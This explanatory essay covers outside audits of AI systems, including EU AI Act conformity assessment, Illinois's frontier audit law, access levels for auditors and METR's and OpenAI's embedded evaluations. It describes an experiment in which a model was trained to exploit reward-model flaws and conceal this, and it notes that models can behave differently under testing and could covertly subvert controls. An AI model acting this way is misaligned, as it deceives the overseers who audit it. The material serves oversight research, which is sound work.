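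Average performance is a poor guide to whether a system is still the same. Ferrario's *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act* (2026) gives the example of a hospital system that ranks emergency patients. After a disease outbreak, the provider retrains it overnight for about a month and adds new fairness rules, while the hospital's engineers make their own changes. Its accuracy stays stable, but its explanations stop being useful and some doctors no longer trust it. Ferrario and Hatherley warn that even a permitted update can make what users have learned about when to rely on a system wrong without their noticing. They propose telling users about a change only when it passes a set threshold, because a notice about every update would overwhelm them.

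A system can also become unsafe when nobody has modified it. CERRE describes a hospital where one system estimates surgical risk, and that estimate sets how readily a second system raises an alarm about a patient after the operation. A routine update improves the first system but slightly changes what its scores mean, so the second may miss patients in danger. Neither system, considered separately, has undergone a substantial modification. Someone has to test the two together, but the definition of substantial modification does not make clear who.

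One response is to make fewer changes. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) studied AI agents for credit work that revise the software around their underlying model. The system adopted at most 4 revisions in a run when a gate screened them, compared with up to 13 without the gate. Fewer revisions would be easier for an auditor to follow, but the number alone does not show whether the gate let the right ones through.

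### Frontier models before release

A credit-scoring system can hurt applicants only once a lender uses it, but a frontier model can do damage before it becomes a product, because a thief could steal it or the developer's staff could give it access to sensitive systems too early. An audit of OpenAI's public products alone would not have covered the testing environment behind the Hugging Face break-in.

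The first audit should come before training. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* suggests that developers set limits in advance, such as zero tolerance for help with biological or nuclear weapons. An outside auditor could check that these limits exist and that security is strong enough for the model the company expects to build. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have already taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier companies. A stolen model is especially dangerous because the thief can run it without the public version's safeguards and the developer cannot recall it.

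During training, the auditor can test intermediate versions of the system and compare the company's records with the computing power it used. A large unexplained gap might mean a hidden training run or just poor records, and either is a reason to pause. But this accounting is technically hard, and Brundage and colleagues expect less intensive audits to accept the company's figures without checking them.

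Internal use needs its own audit because developers have many models besides the public one, including research models, previews for partners, versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor may examine the best-behaved model and miss a riskier one, so the audit should start from a complete list of models. A sensible rule would bar any new model from changing the company's code or reaching the internet until staff can see what it does and shut it off.

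European law is less suited to the period before release. CERRE explains that the AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. It can be hard to tell which testing is exempt, because developers often try out unreleased models on public comparison sites or on a selection of existing users. The idea of substantial modification is also hard to apply to general-purpose systems, because they usually have no first assessment to compare a change with. A frontier auditor would have to tie findings to a model's abilities and safeguards rather than to a single intended purpose.

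### Keeping an audit current

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine each part of a company as often as that part tends to change. Management, safety culture and security change slowly, so a deep review once or twice a year may be enough. A training run, a release or a serious incident should each trigger a separate review. Automated monitoring should cover things that can change within hours, such as the model's behaviour and settings.

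Changes to a model's settings can make it more dangerous without any retraining. The developer might relax a filter, connect the model to a search engine or send some users to a different version. Each audit finding should therefore list the conditions it depends on. For example, an auditor might conclude that a model gives no reliable help with cyberattacks, provided that a certain filter is on and the model cannot run code. If the company then lets the model run code, the finding should automatically stop applying until someone repeats the test. A certificate that stayed valid for a year regardless of such changes would mislead its readers once one occurred.

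Under aviation's version of this rule, organisations must seek an amended certificate if changes mean they no longer meet the requirements of their current one. But AI developers change their products much more often, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change in a model's abilities should trigger a new audit. A threshold that is too low will overwhelm auditors with trivial alerts, and one that is too high will leave certificates in force after they have stopped being accurate.

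*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that large audits after release need software to pick out the relevant records, which adds another possible source of error. The company being audited usually runs this software. An auditor should therefore test it, for instance by planting known faults and counting how many it catches.

Monitoring is useful only if the company can act on the results. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing AI components together, found that 51.7% of the articles discussed deployment, mostly what to do after something had gone wrong, such as returning to an earlier version. A company can do that only if it has kept a working copy, and an auditor can check for one before release.

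### Does every stage need an outside auditor?

Outside audits at every stage would slow companies down. Even a limited audit of one frontier system typically takes a few weeks, so a developer that updates its product weekly could not wait for an audit of each update. Waiting could also be dangerous when an update fixes a security flaw, so the company should release such a fix at once and have the auditor review it afterwards.

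Each additional audit gives more people a chance to leak secrets, and the danger is greatest during training, when the data and the unfinished model are most valuable to a rival. Auditors can reduce this risk by working at the company's offices or on its devices. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) explores mathematical proofs that can show a system has a required property without revealing the system itself. Such proofs could help verify narrow technical claims but could not show whether managers ignore warnings.

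CERRE notes that under the EU's general guide to product rules, a company that modifies a product does not have to repeat tests on the parts that the change does not affect. Auditors can also avoid duplicated work by reusing a sound audit of an underlying model when they assess the many products built on it.

These objections rule out requiring a full outside audit at every stage, but they don't justify auditing only once, before release. An outsider can often inspect a stage afterwards if the company kept good records. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) suggests that providers of hiring tools log the date, the person responsible and the reason for each change. Such a log takes little work to keep, but it is good evidence only if the company cannot alter it without being detected.

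The depth of an outside audit should depend on the risk. The credit-scoring system needs a full outside audit before its first use. It needs another before the lender uses it on a new group of applicants, covering the earlier conclusions that no longer apply. For the yearly retraining, the auditor could read the log and repeat the tests of accuracy and group differences, which might take days instead of weeks.

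A frontier developer needs outside auditors earlier and for longer than a credit vendor does, because good records cannot undo the theft or escape of a model. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a limited audit of one system would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and that continuous examination of a whole company could cost several million dollars a year. That annual cost would be hard to justify for a credit vendor, but it is small compared with the damage a stolen frontier model could do.

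## How much must auditors see, and how sure can they be?

The questions an audit can answer depend on the evidence the auditor sees. An auditor who can only question a model may find that it gives dangerous answers, but will not learn whether the company already knew. More access supports stronger conclusions but puts more secrets at risk. Frontier developers have mostly decided for themselves how much to show auditors.

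### Kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) gave the first full account of what each kind of access allows auditors to do. With "black-box" access, the auditor can send the model inputs and read its outputs. With "white-box" access, the auditor can inspect the model's internals, including its weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model responds. "Outside-the-box" access covers related material, such as training data, code, documents and the company's own test results.

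Queries show what a system does. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats them as the minimum for an informative audit, because the answers come from the system rather than from somebody's description of it. An auditor of a hiring tool could submit 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the scores. But if the scores differ, queries alone rarely show why, and they cover only the inputs the auditor thought to try.

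With access to a model's internals, an auditor can search for faults instead of guessing where they are. Software can calculate which small changes to a question would most increase the chance of a forbidden answer. The auditor can also fine-tune a copy of the model, which means training it a little further. Suppose a model refuses every question about dangerous viruses. It may lack expert knowledge, or it may have been trained not to reveal it. If a little extra training gets it to give expert answers, anyone who stole the weights could get those answers too.

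Records let auditors see how the company reached its conclusions. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic based the argument partly on a staff survey, and its summary had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR also thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the risk. It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

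Interviews can reveal things nobody wrote down, such as whether staff still follow a safety procedure when a deadline is close. People may slant their answers to protect their employer or themselves, so an auditor should check what they say against the records. For some risks, this kind of evidence matters more than any test of the model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that safety also depends on whether the company's monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to an alarm.

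### A hunt for a planted objective

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, by Samuel Marks and colleagues, describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment that tested how much access matters. Developers often use automated graders, called reward models, to score a model's answers during training, and these graders can have flaws. The researchers trained a language model on invented documents about 52 such flaws, one of which was that the graders supposedly gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of the flaws and conceal this. The model would add chocolate to dishes that did not need it.

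Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three could examine its weights and training data, and all three discovered its hidden objective. Their methods included searching the data, questioning the model, and using interpretability tools, which translate a model's internal activity into concepts people can understand. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

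The result supports Casper and colleagues, but the experiment was small. Only one team worked with queries alone, and it may have failed for lack of skill or luck. The successful teams had both weights and data, so their success does not show which of the two an auditor needs more. The search was also easier than a real one because the training data contained documents that described the flaws outright. An accidental fault may leave no such evidence, and nobody would tell the auditor that there was something to find.

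### How many tests are enough?

Random testing is a poor way to find rare faults. If a fault appears in a fraction *p* of uses, the chance that it appears in none of *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. An auditor who runs 10,000 trials therefore has a 37% chance of missing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the auditor needs about 30,000 trials (ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999)).

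A fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses can still do a lot of harm, because a service that handles 100 million requests a day would produce it 10,000 times a day. For a fault that occurs once in a million uses, an auditor would need about three million trials to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

These figures assume that the auditor recognises every failure. If the software that grades the answers catches only half of them, the auditor needs 60,000 trials instead of 30,000. The trials must also be independent and resemble real use, so 30,000 rewordings of one question would not be enough. Even a test that finds no failures applies only to ordinary users, because an attacker searches for rare failures and can repeat any he finds. Models can also behave differently when an interaction looks like a test.

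Deeper access can help auditors find rare faults. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would turn up about 1,000 times in ten million real ones, and an auditor with access to the logs could use software to pick out suspicious cases. An auditor with access to the model's weights can search directly for inputs that cause the failure. Neither method proves that a fault is absent, but both make much better use of the auditor's time than asking random questions.

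### Four levels of assurance

Audits vary so much in depth that readers need to know how much confidence each one deserves. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust.

| Level | What the auditor assumes | What the audit can rule out | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
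| AAL-1 | Most of what the company says about the system is true | Faults in a particular system that the agreed tests would catch | The best existing practice; the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Some company statements are true, but the auditor checks more of them against non-public evidence | Many false or careless claims, including some about the wider organisation | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
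| AAL-3 | Little, across all relevant systems and processes | Most errors and simpler kinds of concealment | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Nothing that would let the company deceive the auditor on an important point | Materially significant deception | Not yet feasible |

At AAL-1, an auditor might test a model thoroughly without knowing that the company runs a riskier one internally. At AAL-2, the auditor would interview staff and read internal records, and would have a fair chance of learning about the other model. But a company determined to hide it could still coach its staff and hand over incomplete records.

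Brundage and colleagues judged the two highest levels infeasible for technical and organisational reasons. To rule out deception, an auditor has to establish, for example, that the company has no undisclosed model or secret training run. That would require a reliable account of what the company's chips had been doing, and logs that the company could not alter. Auditors would also need enough staff to cover a whole developer, and secure ways to examine its most valuable secrets. They call for research and early pilots to develop these methods.

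AAL-2 is therefore the most that a law could realistically demand for now. An audit at that level would catch carelessness, wishful thinking and clumsy lies. Deterring more skillful deception would require penalties for misleading an auditor and protection for staff who report it.

### METR inside Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in autumn 2026 is the best public example of what deeper access can add. METR produced reviews under two quite different arrangements.

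The first review was *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The METR team's only source was the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions before publication.

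Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low. They attributed this mostly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". One confidential document contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

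METR had much more access in its second project, an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They held around fifteen interviews and examined data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the access as "employee-like", but Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

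METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Its main measure, an index that combines many tests, gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

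Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR still published its headline conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But readers cannot tell whether they would have reached the same conclusions from the full evidence. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an equally competent reader might have settled on a different figure.

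The public still learned something from the redacted assessment that Anthropic had not disclosed. In August, Anthropic said in its public report that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. Describing that as "less than two" is accurate but misleading.

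The gap mattered for Anthropic's own safety rules. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outsiders could not have made that judgement from the public report alone.

### OpenAI's four assessors

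OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators employee-level access too. In November, OpenAI announced pilots with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilots appear much more restrictive than what Altman promised. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory and one of the four, states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

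The terms differ a good deal between the four. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collects most of them.

| Assessor | Question | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developer, and would anyone notice? | Six people for four months; selected models, intermediate versions, training data, monitoring systems and staff | Two reports, with limits on the use of staff interviews |
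| Goodfire | What is happening inside a model during training? | Model internals | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |
| METR | Did misaligned behaviour arise in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, which trains a model by rewarding good results? | Samples of intermediate versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Independent, but OpenAI may redact confidential information |
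| Transluce | Do OpenAI's own tests catch deception and manipulation? | Six weeks; a handful of models, their written reasoning and selected tests | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Two of the restrictions could hide important findings. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a manager had ignored a warning, and no record of the warning existed, OpenAI could decline to confirm the story. Apollo could then report the refusal but not the warning. Transluce will examine at least one internal-only model but cannot publish the results, although the Hugging Face break-in began in internal use.

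Other terms limit the damage. OpenAI is not allowed to ask Apollo to redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Transluce will disclose which access requests OpenAI refused and give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can act on findings the public never sees, but the public then has to trust the committee.

Goodfire's role is the furthest from an audit, since its main readers are the researchers whose work it examines. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work. He welcomes the programme as a whole, because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but thinks it falls well short of Altman's promise. Anthropic gives METR broader access and cannot veto METR's reports, but the November redactions suggest that broad access does not guarantee an informative published report.

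The pilots also reflect a disagreement about what embedded evaluators are for. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that they verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. Apollo will test four such claims at OpenAI, including that models have not tried to subvert their controls during internal use. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that most of companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify, and that no company makes claims covering all the important questions. Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, wants evaluators to form their own hypotheses and gather new evidence.

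Apollo's approach gives a clear result, but a company can pass by claiming little. An evaluator who follows Cotra's advice is more likely to find a problem nobody anticipated, but less likely to produce a verdict a regulator can enforce. METR's assessment at OpenAI is somewhere between the two, because OpenAI chose the training run but METR sets its own priorities within it.

### Protecting secrets without emptying the audit

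Confidentiality affects an audit very differently depending on whether evidence is hidden from most of the audit team, from the auditor altogether, or only from the public.

Limiting access within the audit team does the least harm to the audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few auditors, at the company's offices and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The auditors can still use what they see to reach a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that an AI system could analyse or summarise material that no outsider may see. This is riskier because the auditor has to trust the system's output. The auditor should at least choose the questions and test the system on examples with known answers.

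If the auditor cannot see the evidence at all, the audit is incomplete, and the auditor should limit the conclusion to what they could examine.

Redacting the published report leaves the auditor's conclusion intact but prevents others from checking it. Cotra argues that this loses much of an investigation's value because other developers cannot copy good safety methods they cannot read about, outside scientists cannot challenge the reasoning, and nobody can tell a rigorous evaluator from a lenient one. The last problem matters most for audits, because a company that can hide the evidence can hire a friendly auditor with little risk of exposure.

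The case for redaction is stronger for some secrets than for others. Few people would want an auditor to publish a working method for making a biological weapon. The case is less clear for research methods. Anthropic's argument that its data could speed up its competitors is partly commercial, but it is also a safety argument for anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast. Outsiders can't judge how far this argument justified the November redactions, because they can't see what Anthropic removed.

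Someone independent could judge the redactions for them. In an earlier review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by its models, METR (2025) read the full and redacted versions and publicly concluded that the redactions were justified on balance. The November assessment needed a similar check from someone other than METR or Anthropic. A regulator or a second evaluator could read the full report and publish an opinion on whether the cuts were necessary and whether they left a misleading impression. Redactions could also expire, since a test score that would help a competitor today may be harmless to publish in a year.

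At a minimum, an auditor should be free to disclose what the company withheld and how this affected the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right as an essential part of Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, and METR had a similar right at Anthropic. But this right does not give the auditor access to the withheld evidence. Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. A statute can take that decision away from the company, and Illinois law already includes rights of access.

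## Which laws now require an outside audit of AI?

By December 2026, only a few laws required an outside audit of AI, and the two most far-reaching had yet to take effect. The EU's AI Act will require outside assessment of some high-risk systems from December 2027, and Illinois will require the largest frontier developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028. The audits already required are narrower. New York City requires them for hiring tools, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires them for very large online platforms.

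### The AI Act's two routes

The AI Act's main requirements apply to high-risk systems and cover matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Before placing such a system on the market, its provider (usually the developer) must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets these requirements. The provider carries out the assessment itself under the procedure called internal control. The alternative is an assessment by a notified body, an outside assessor that an EU member state has designated for this work.

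A system can count as high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III to the act lists sensitive uses, including biometrics, education, employment and credit. Annex I lists existing EU product laws, such as those on toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system that is one of these products, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the product law requires an outside assessment.

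| Type of system | Who carries out the assessment | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric system whose provider fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Any other biometric system in Annex III | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| All other uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
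| AI in products such as toys, lifts and medical devices | Usually a notified body, but some product laws let the manufacturer rely on standards instead | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery, cars and aircraft | Depends on each sector's own law | Varies |

The biometric systems in Annex III of the EU AI Act identify people at a distance, sort them into categories or infer their emotions. Article 43 requires an outside assessor, called a notified body, to assess these systems if there are no harmonised standards and no common specifications, which are technical rules the European Commission can adopt when standards are missing. The same applies if the provider follows a standard only in part, or ignores common specifications that exist. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public market surveillance authority does the assessment instead.

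Outside assessment of biometric systems may become rarer as standards improve. If no standard is ready when the rules start to apply, a company selling software that recognises faces in camera footage must go to a notified body. If a standard appears two years later and the company follows all of it, the company may assess its next product itself. The act therefore requires an outside assessor when that assessor has the least to measure against.

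Manufacturers of some products can also avoid a notified body by following standards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, confirms that they keep this option when the product contains high-risk AI, but only if they also apply harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

AI in some dangerous products is exempt from the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, give the example of custom-made medical devices. EU product law does not require outside assessment of most of these devices, even when a fault could kill. The AI Act bases its definition of high risk on that law, so AI in these devices does not count as high-risk, and its maker does not have to meet the requirements or assess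 the AI against them. Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's accreditation body but write in their own name, call for an urgent correction, which the Digital Omnibus did not make.

EU machinery law already requires outside assessment of machines whose safety functions rely on machine learning that changes their behaviour over time. The Digital Omnibus removed machinery from the AI Act's assessment procedures and requires the Commission to add matching AI requirements to the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

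### What a notified body does

Under the procedure in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body examines the provider's quality management system, meaning the rules and responsibilities by which the company designs, tests and monitors its AI. It also examines the technical documentation of the particular system. The provider chooses the notified body but must declare in writing that it has not made the same application to another, which makes it harder to shop around for a lenient assessor.

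The notified body has a right to full access to the data the provider used to train and test the system, where its task requires it. It can ask for more evidence or further tests, and it must run adequate tests itself if the provider's do not satisfy it. It can get access to the model's parameters only after exhausting all other reasonable ways of checking the system, and it must give reasons for its request.

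That order is reasonable for face recognition, since an assessor can learn a lot by testing the software on pictures the assessor supplies. It works less well for finding faults that a model conceals, such as the planted objective in Anthropic's experiment.

If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate; otherwise it must refuse and give detailed reasons. If the training data caused the failure, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. Under the European Commission's *Article 44*, a certificate lasts up to four years for an Annex III system and up to five for an Annex I product, and the provider can renew it after a reassessment. If the system stops meeting the requirements, the notified body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the provider corrects the fault by a deadline. Providers can appeal the notified body's decisions.

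The software may change every month during the certificate's four-year term, so the provider must tell the notified body about any change that could affect the system's compliance or purpose. The notified body then decides whether the change needs a new assessment or just a supplement to the certificate. It also carries out periodic audits to check that the provider follows its approved procedures, and may visit the developer's premises and test the system again as part of them. Annex VII does not set a frequency for these audits. It requires the notified body to give the audit report to the provider but does not require publication.

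### Why most high-risk systems escape outside assessment

Providers of tools for hiring, credit scoring, marking exams and most other Annex III uses assess their own systems, even if no standard exists. A provider can skip this assessment if it concludes that its system poses no significant risk and so is not high-risk. This might be because the system only performs a narrow procedural task, for example. The provider must document this conclusion and register the system, but nobody outside the company has to agree before release.

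The European Commission's *Recital 125* explains that the act limits outside assessment of Annex III systems "at least in an initial phase" because professional certifiers have experience mainly in product safety, and these systems pose different kinds of risk. The concern is sensible, since an inspector who knows how to test a lift has no obvious expertise in whether an exam-marking program treats pupils fairly. Sending every hiring tool to a notified body before enough of these bodies were competent would lead to long queues or careless approvals. Public authorities can still investigate providers who assess themselves and ask for their documentation.

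But certifiers' inexperience does not make providers good judges of their own work. Jacobs and colleagues add that internal control involves only a one-time check of the provider's quality management and its plans for monitoring the system. Nobody has to check later whether the provider follows those plans, although AI systems can become less accurate or more biased with use. The act is also inconsistent, because it requires an outside assessment when standards are missing for biometrics, but not when they are missing for hiring or credit.

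The Commission can change this without a new law. Article 43 lets it extend the notified body's procedure, "or parts thereof", to other Annex III systems, after considering how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, could block the change within three months, or six if either extends the period. Extending only parts of the procedure would let the Commission require an outsider to check a hiring tool's test results and data, for example, without requiring a full examination of a small company's management.

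### What the 2026 regulation changed

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for products. Standards and national authorities were not ready, so the Digital Omnibus moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, just before the first deadline.

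Many systems will avoid assessment for longer, because the requirements do not apply to a high-risk system that was lawfully on the market before the relevant date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers new copies as well as those already sold. A company that first sells a face-recognition system in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it for years without an assessment, provided the design stays the same. However, providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption spares companies from assessing old products, but it also gives them a reason to release new ones before the deadline.

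The regulation expanded what an assessment of AI in products must cover. Under the 2024 act, an assessor could examine the AI system without checking how the company managed it, unless the product law required that check. Jacobs and colleagues warned that the Commission's proposed amendment added a check of the company's quality management but dropped the requirement to examine the AI itself, so some products could have passed on documented procedures alone. The final text requires both checks, along with continuing surveillance.

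Notified bodies that already work under the product laws can assess AI for now if they meet certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. New codes describe the kinds of AI each body may assess, with separate codes for text, for images and video, and for generative AI. A country can therefore approve a body for medical images without approving it for chatbots. Small and medium-sized companies may submit simplified technical documentation, which notified bodies must accept.

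The regulation also makes the Commission's AI Office responsible for any compulsory outside assessment of a system that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, or that is part of a very large online platform. The Commission delegates the work to a notified body and can end the delegation if the body performs badly, but the provider still pays the body directly. This arrangement will mainly affect biometric systems, because most Annex III systems do not need an outside assessor and AI in products largely falls outside the arrangement.

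### General-purpose models in Europe

Notified bodies assess high-risk systems, not the general-purpose models behind them. Developers of these models have separate duties, which already apply. Steptoe notes that the 2026 regulation did not postpone them. The AI Act requires developers to evaluate models that pose "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, and to test how they respond to attacks. It does not require developers to hire an outsider to do this.

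The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, completed in 2025, goes further by committing developers who sign its safety chapter to have qualified independent evaluators test these models as well. Developers can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search for a suitable evaluator and cannot find one. They can use a code that the Commission has judged adequate to show that they meet their legal duties, but following it does not bring the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard.

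The Commission can also evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. For systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a developer's chatbot, the AI Office can order access, inspect premises within the EU and appoint outside auditors. A company that refuses an inspection could face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. The authorities may choose not to use these powers, and the AI Act does not require any frontier developer to undergo regular outside audits of its models.

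### Illinois: annual audits of frontier developers

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the third US state with a safety law for large AI developers and the first to require an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The bill had wide support in both parties, passing the state senate 52 to 5 and the house 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*).

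The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits only of a "large frontier developer". Such a company has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A small laboratory that belongs to a technology giant could therefore need an audit when an independent start-up with an equally powerful model would not. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies affected.

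The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The company must then hire an auditor every year. The act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports may not appear until well into 2028.

### What Illinois's auditors will check

From 2028, each large frontier developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it responds, how it protects model weights from theft and how it manages the internal use of models. The act defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps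 with weapons of mass destruction, carries out cyberattacks or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The audit does not cover ordinary errors or discrimination.

The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under one section of the act, which include following its own framework. The act does not require the auditor to test a model or decide whether the framework is strict enough, so the Washington Examiner's headline overstates the requirement when it refers to "safety audits of AI models". If a framework allowed release after a week of testing, a company that tested for a week could pass that part of the audit, even if most experts thought a month necessary. The public can read and criticise the framework, but criticism does not affect the audit's result.

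The audit also leaves out duties in other sections of the act. For example, developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has occurred, but the auditor does not have to check whether they did. The auditor does have to examine the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority, which could reveal a safety team that exists mainly in name.

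An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The audit must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, although frontier AI has no settled ones. The company chooses and pays its auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether the ban covers a separate consulting contract.

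### Access, publication and penalties in Illinois

Illinois gives auditors a right to all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the act. This improves on the voluntary arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI, where the developer could refuse. The company can still require auditors to read documents at its offices, and it can restrict note-taking and copying. The act doesn't mention interviews, which contributed to METR's work at Anthropic, so auditors may have to negotiate for access to staff.

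The act also makes it riskier to deceive the auditor. A large frontier developer can be fined for a materially false or misleading statement about whether it follows its framework, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. The act protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report serious dangers or violations to the state, federal authorities or suitable people within the company. This list does not include the auditor, so an engineer who reported only to the auditor might have to rely on Illinois's general whistleblower law.

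The auditor's report must state whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material failures and recommend how to improve compliance. It must also explain the auditor's methods and the kinds of information reviewed, list the staff involved, and disclose conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs it. These details should help readers tell a thorough audit from a superficial one.

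The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The company itself decides what to redact. It may remove material where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law, and must describe and justify the cuts as far as those concerns allow. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency have a right only to the redacted report, though another part of the act implies that they may sometimes hold the full version. Illinois has therefore given the auditor better access, but no one else has a clear right to check the redactions.

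A company that fails to get the audit faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can bring a case. The maximum first fine is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that needs an audit. It may also be less than the cost of a thorough audit, since Brundage and colleagues estimate that continuous examination costs several million dollars a year. Harm to the company's reputation may be a stronger deterrent. A bad report does not block a release or create a separate duty to fix the problem, but it could give the attorney general evidence to seek a fine against the company for breaking its own framework.

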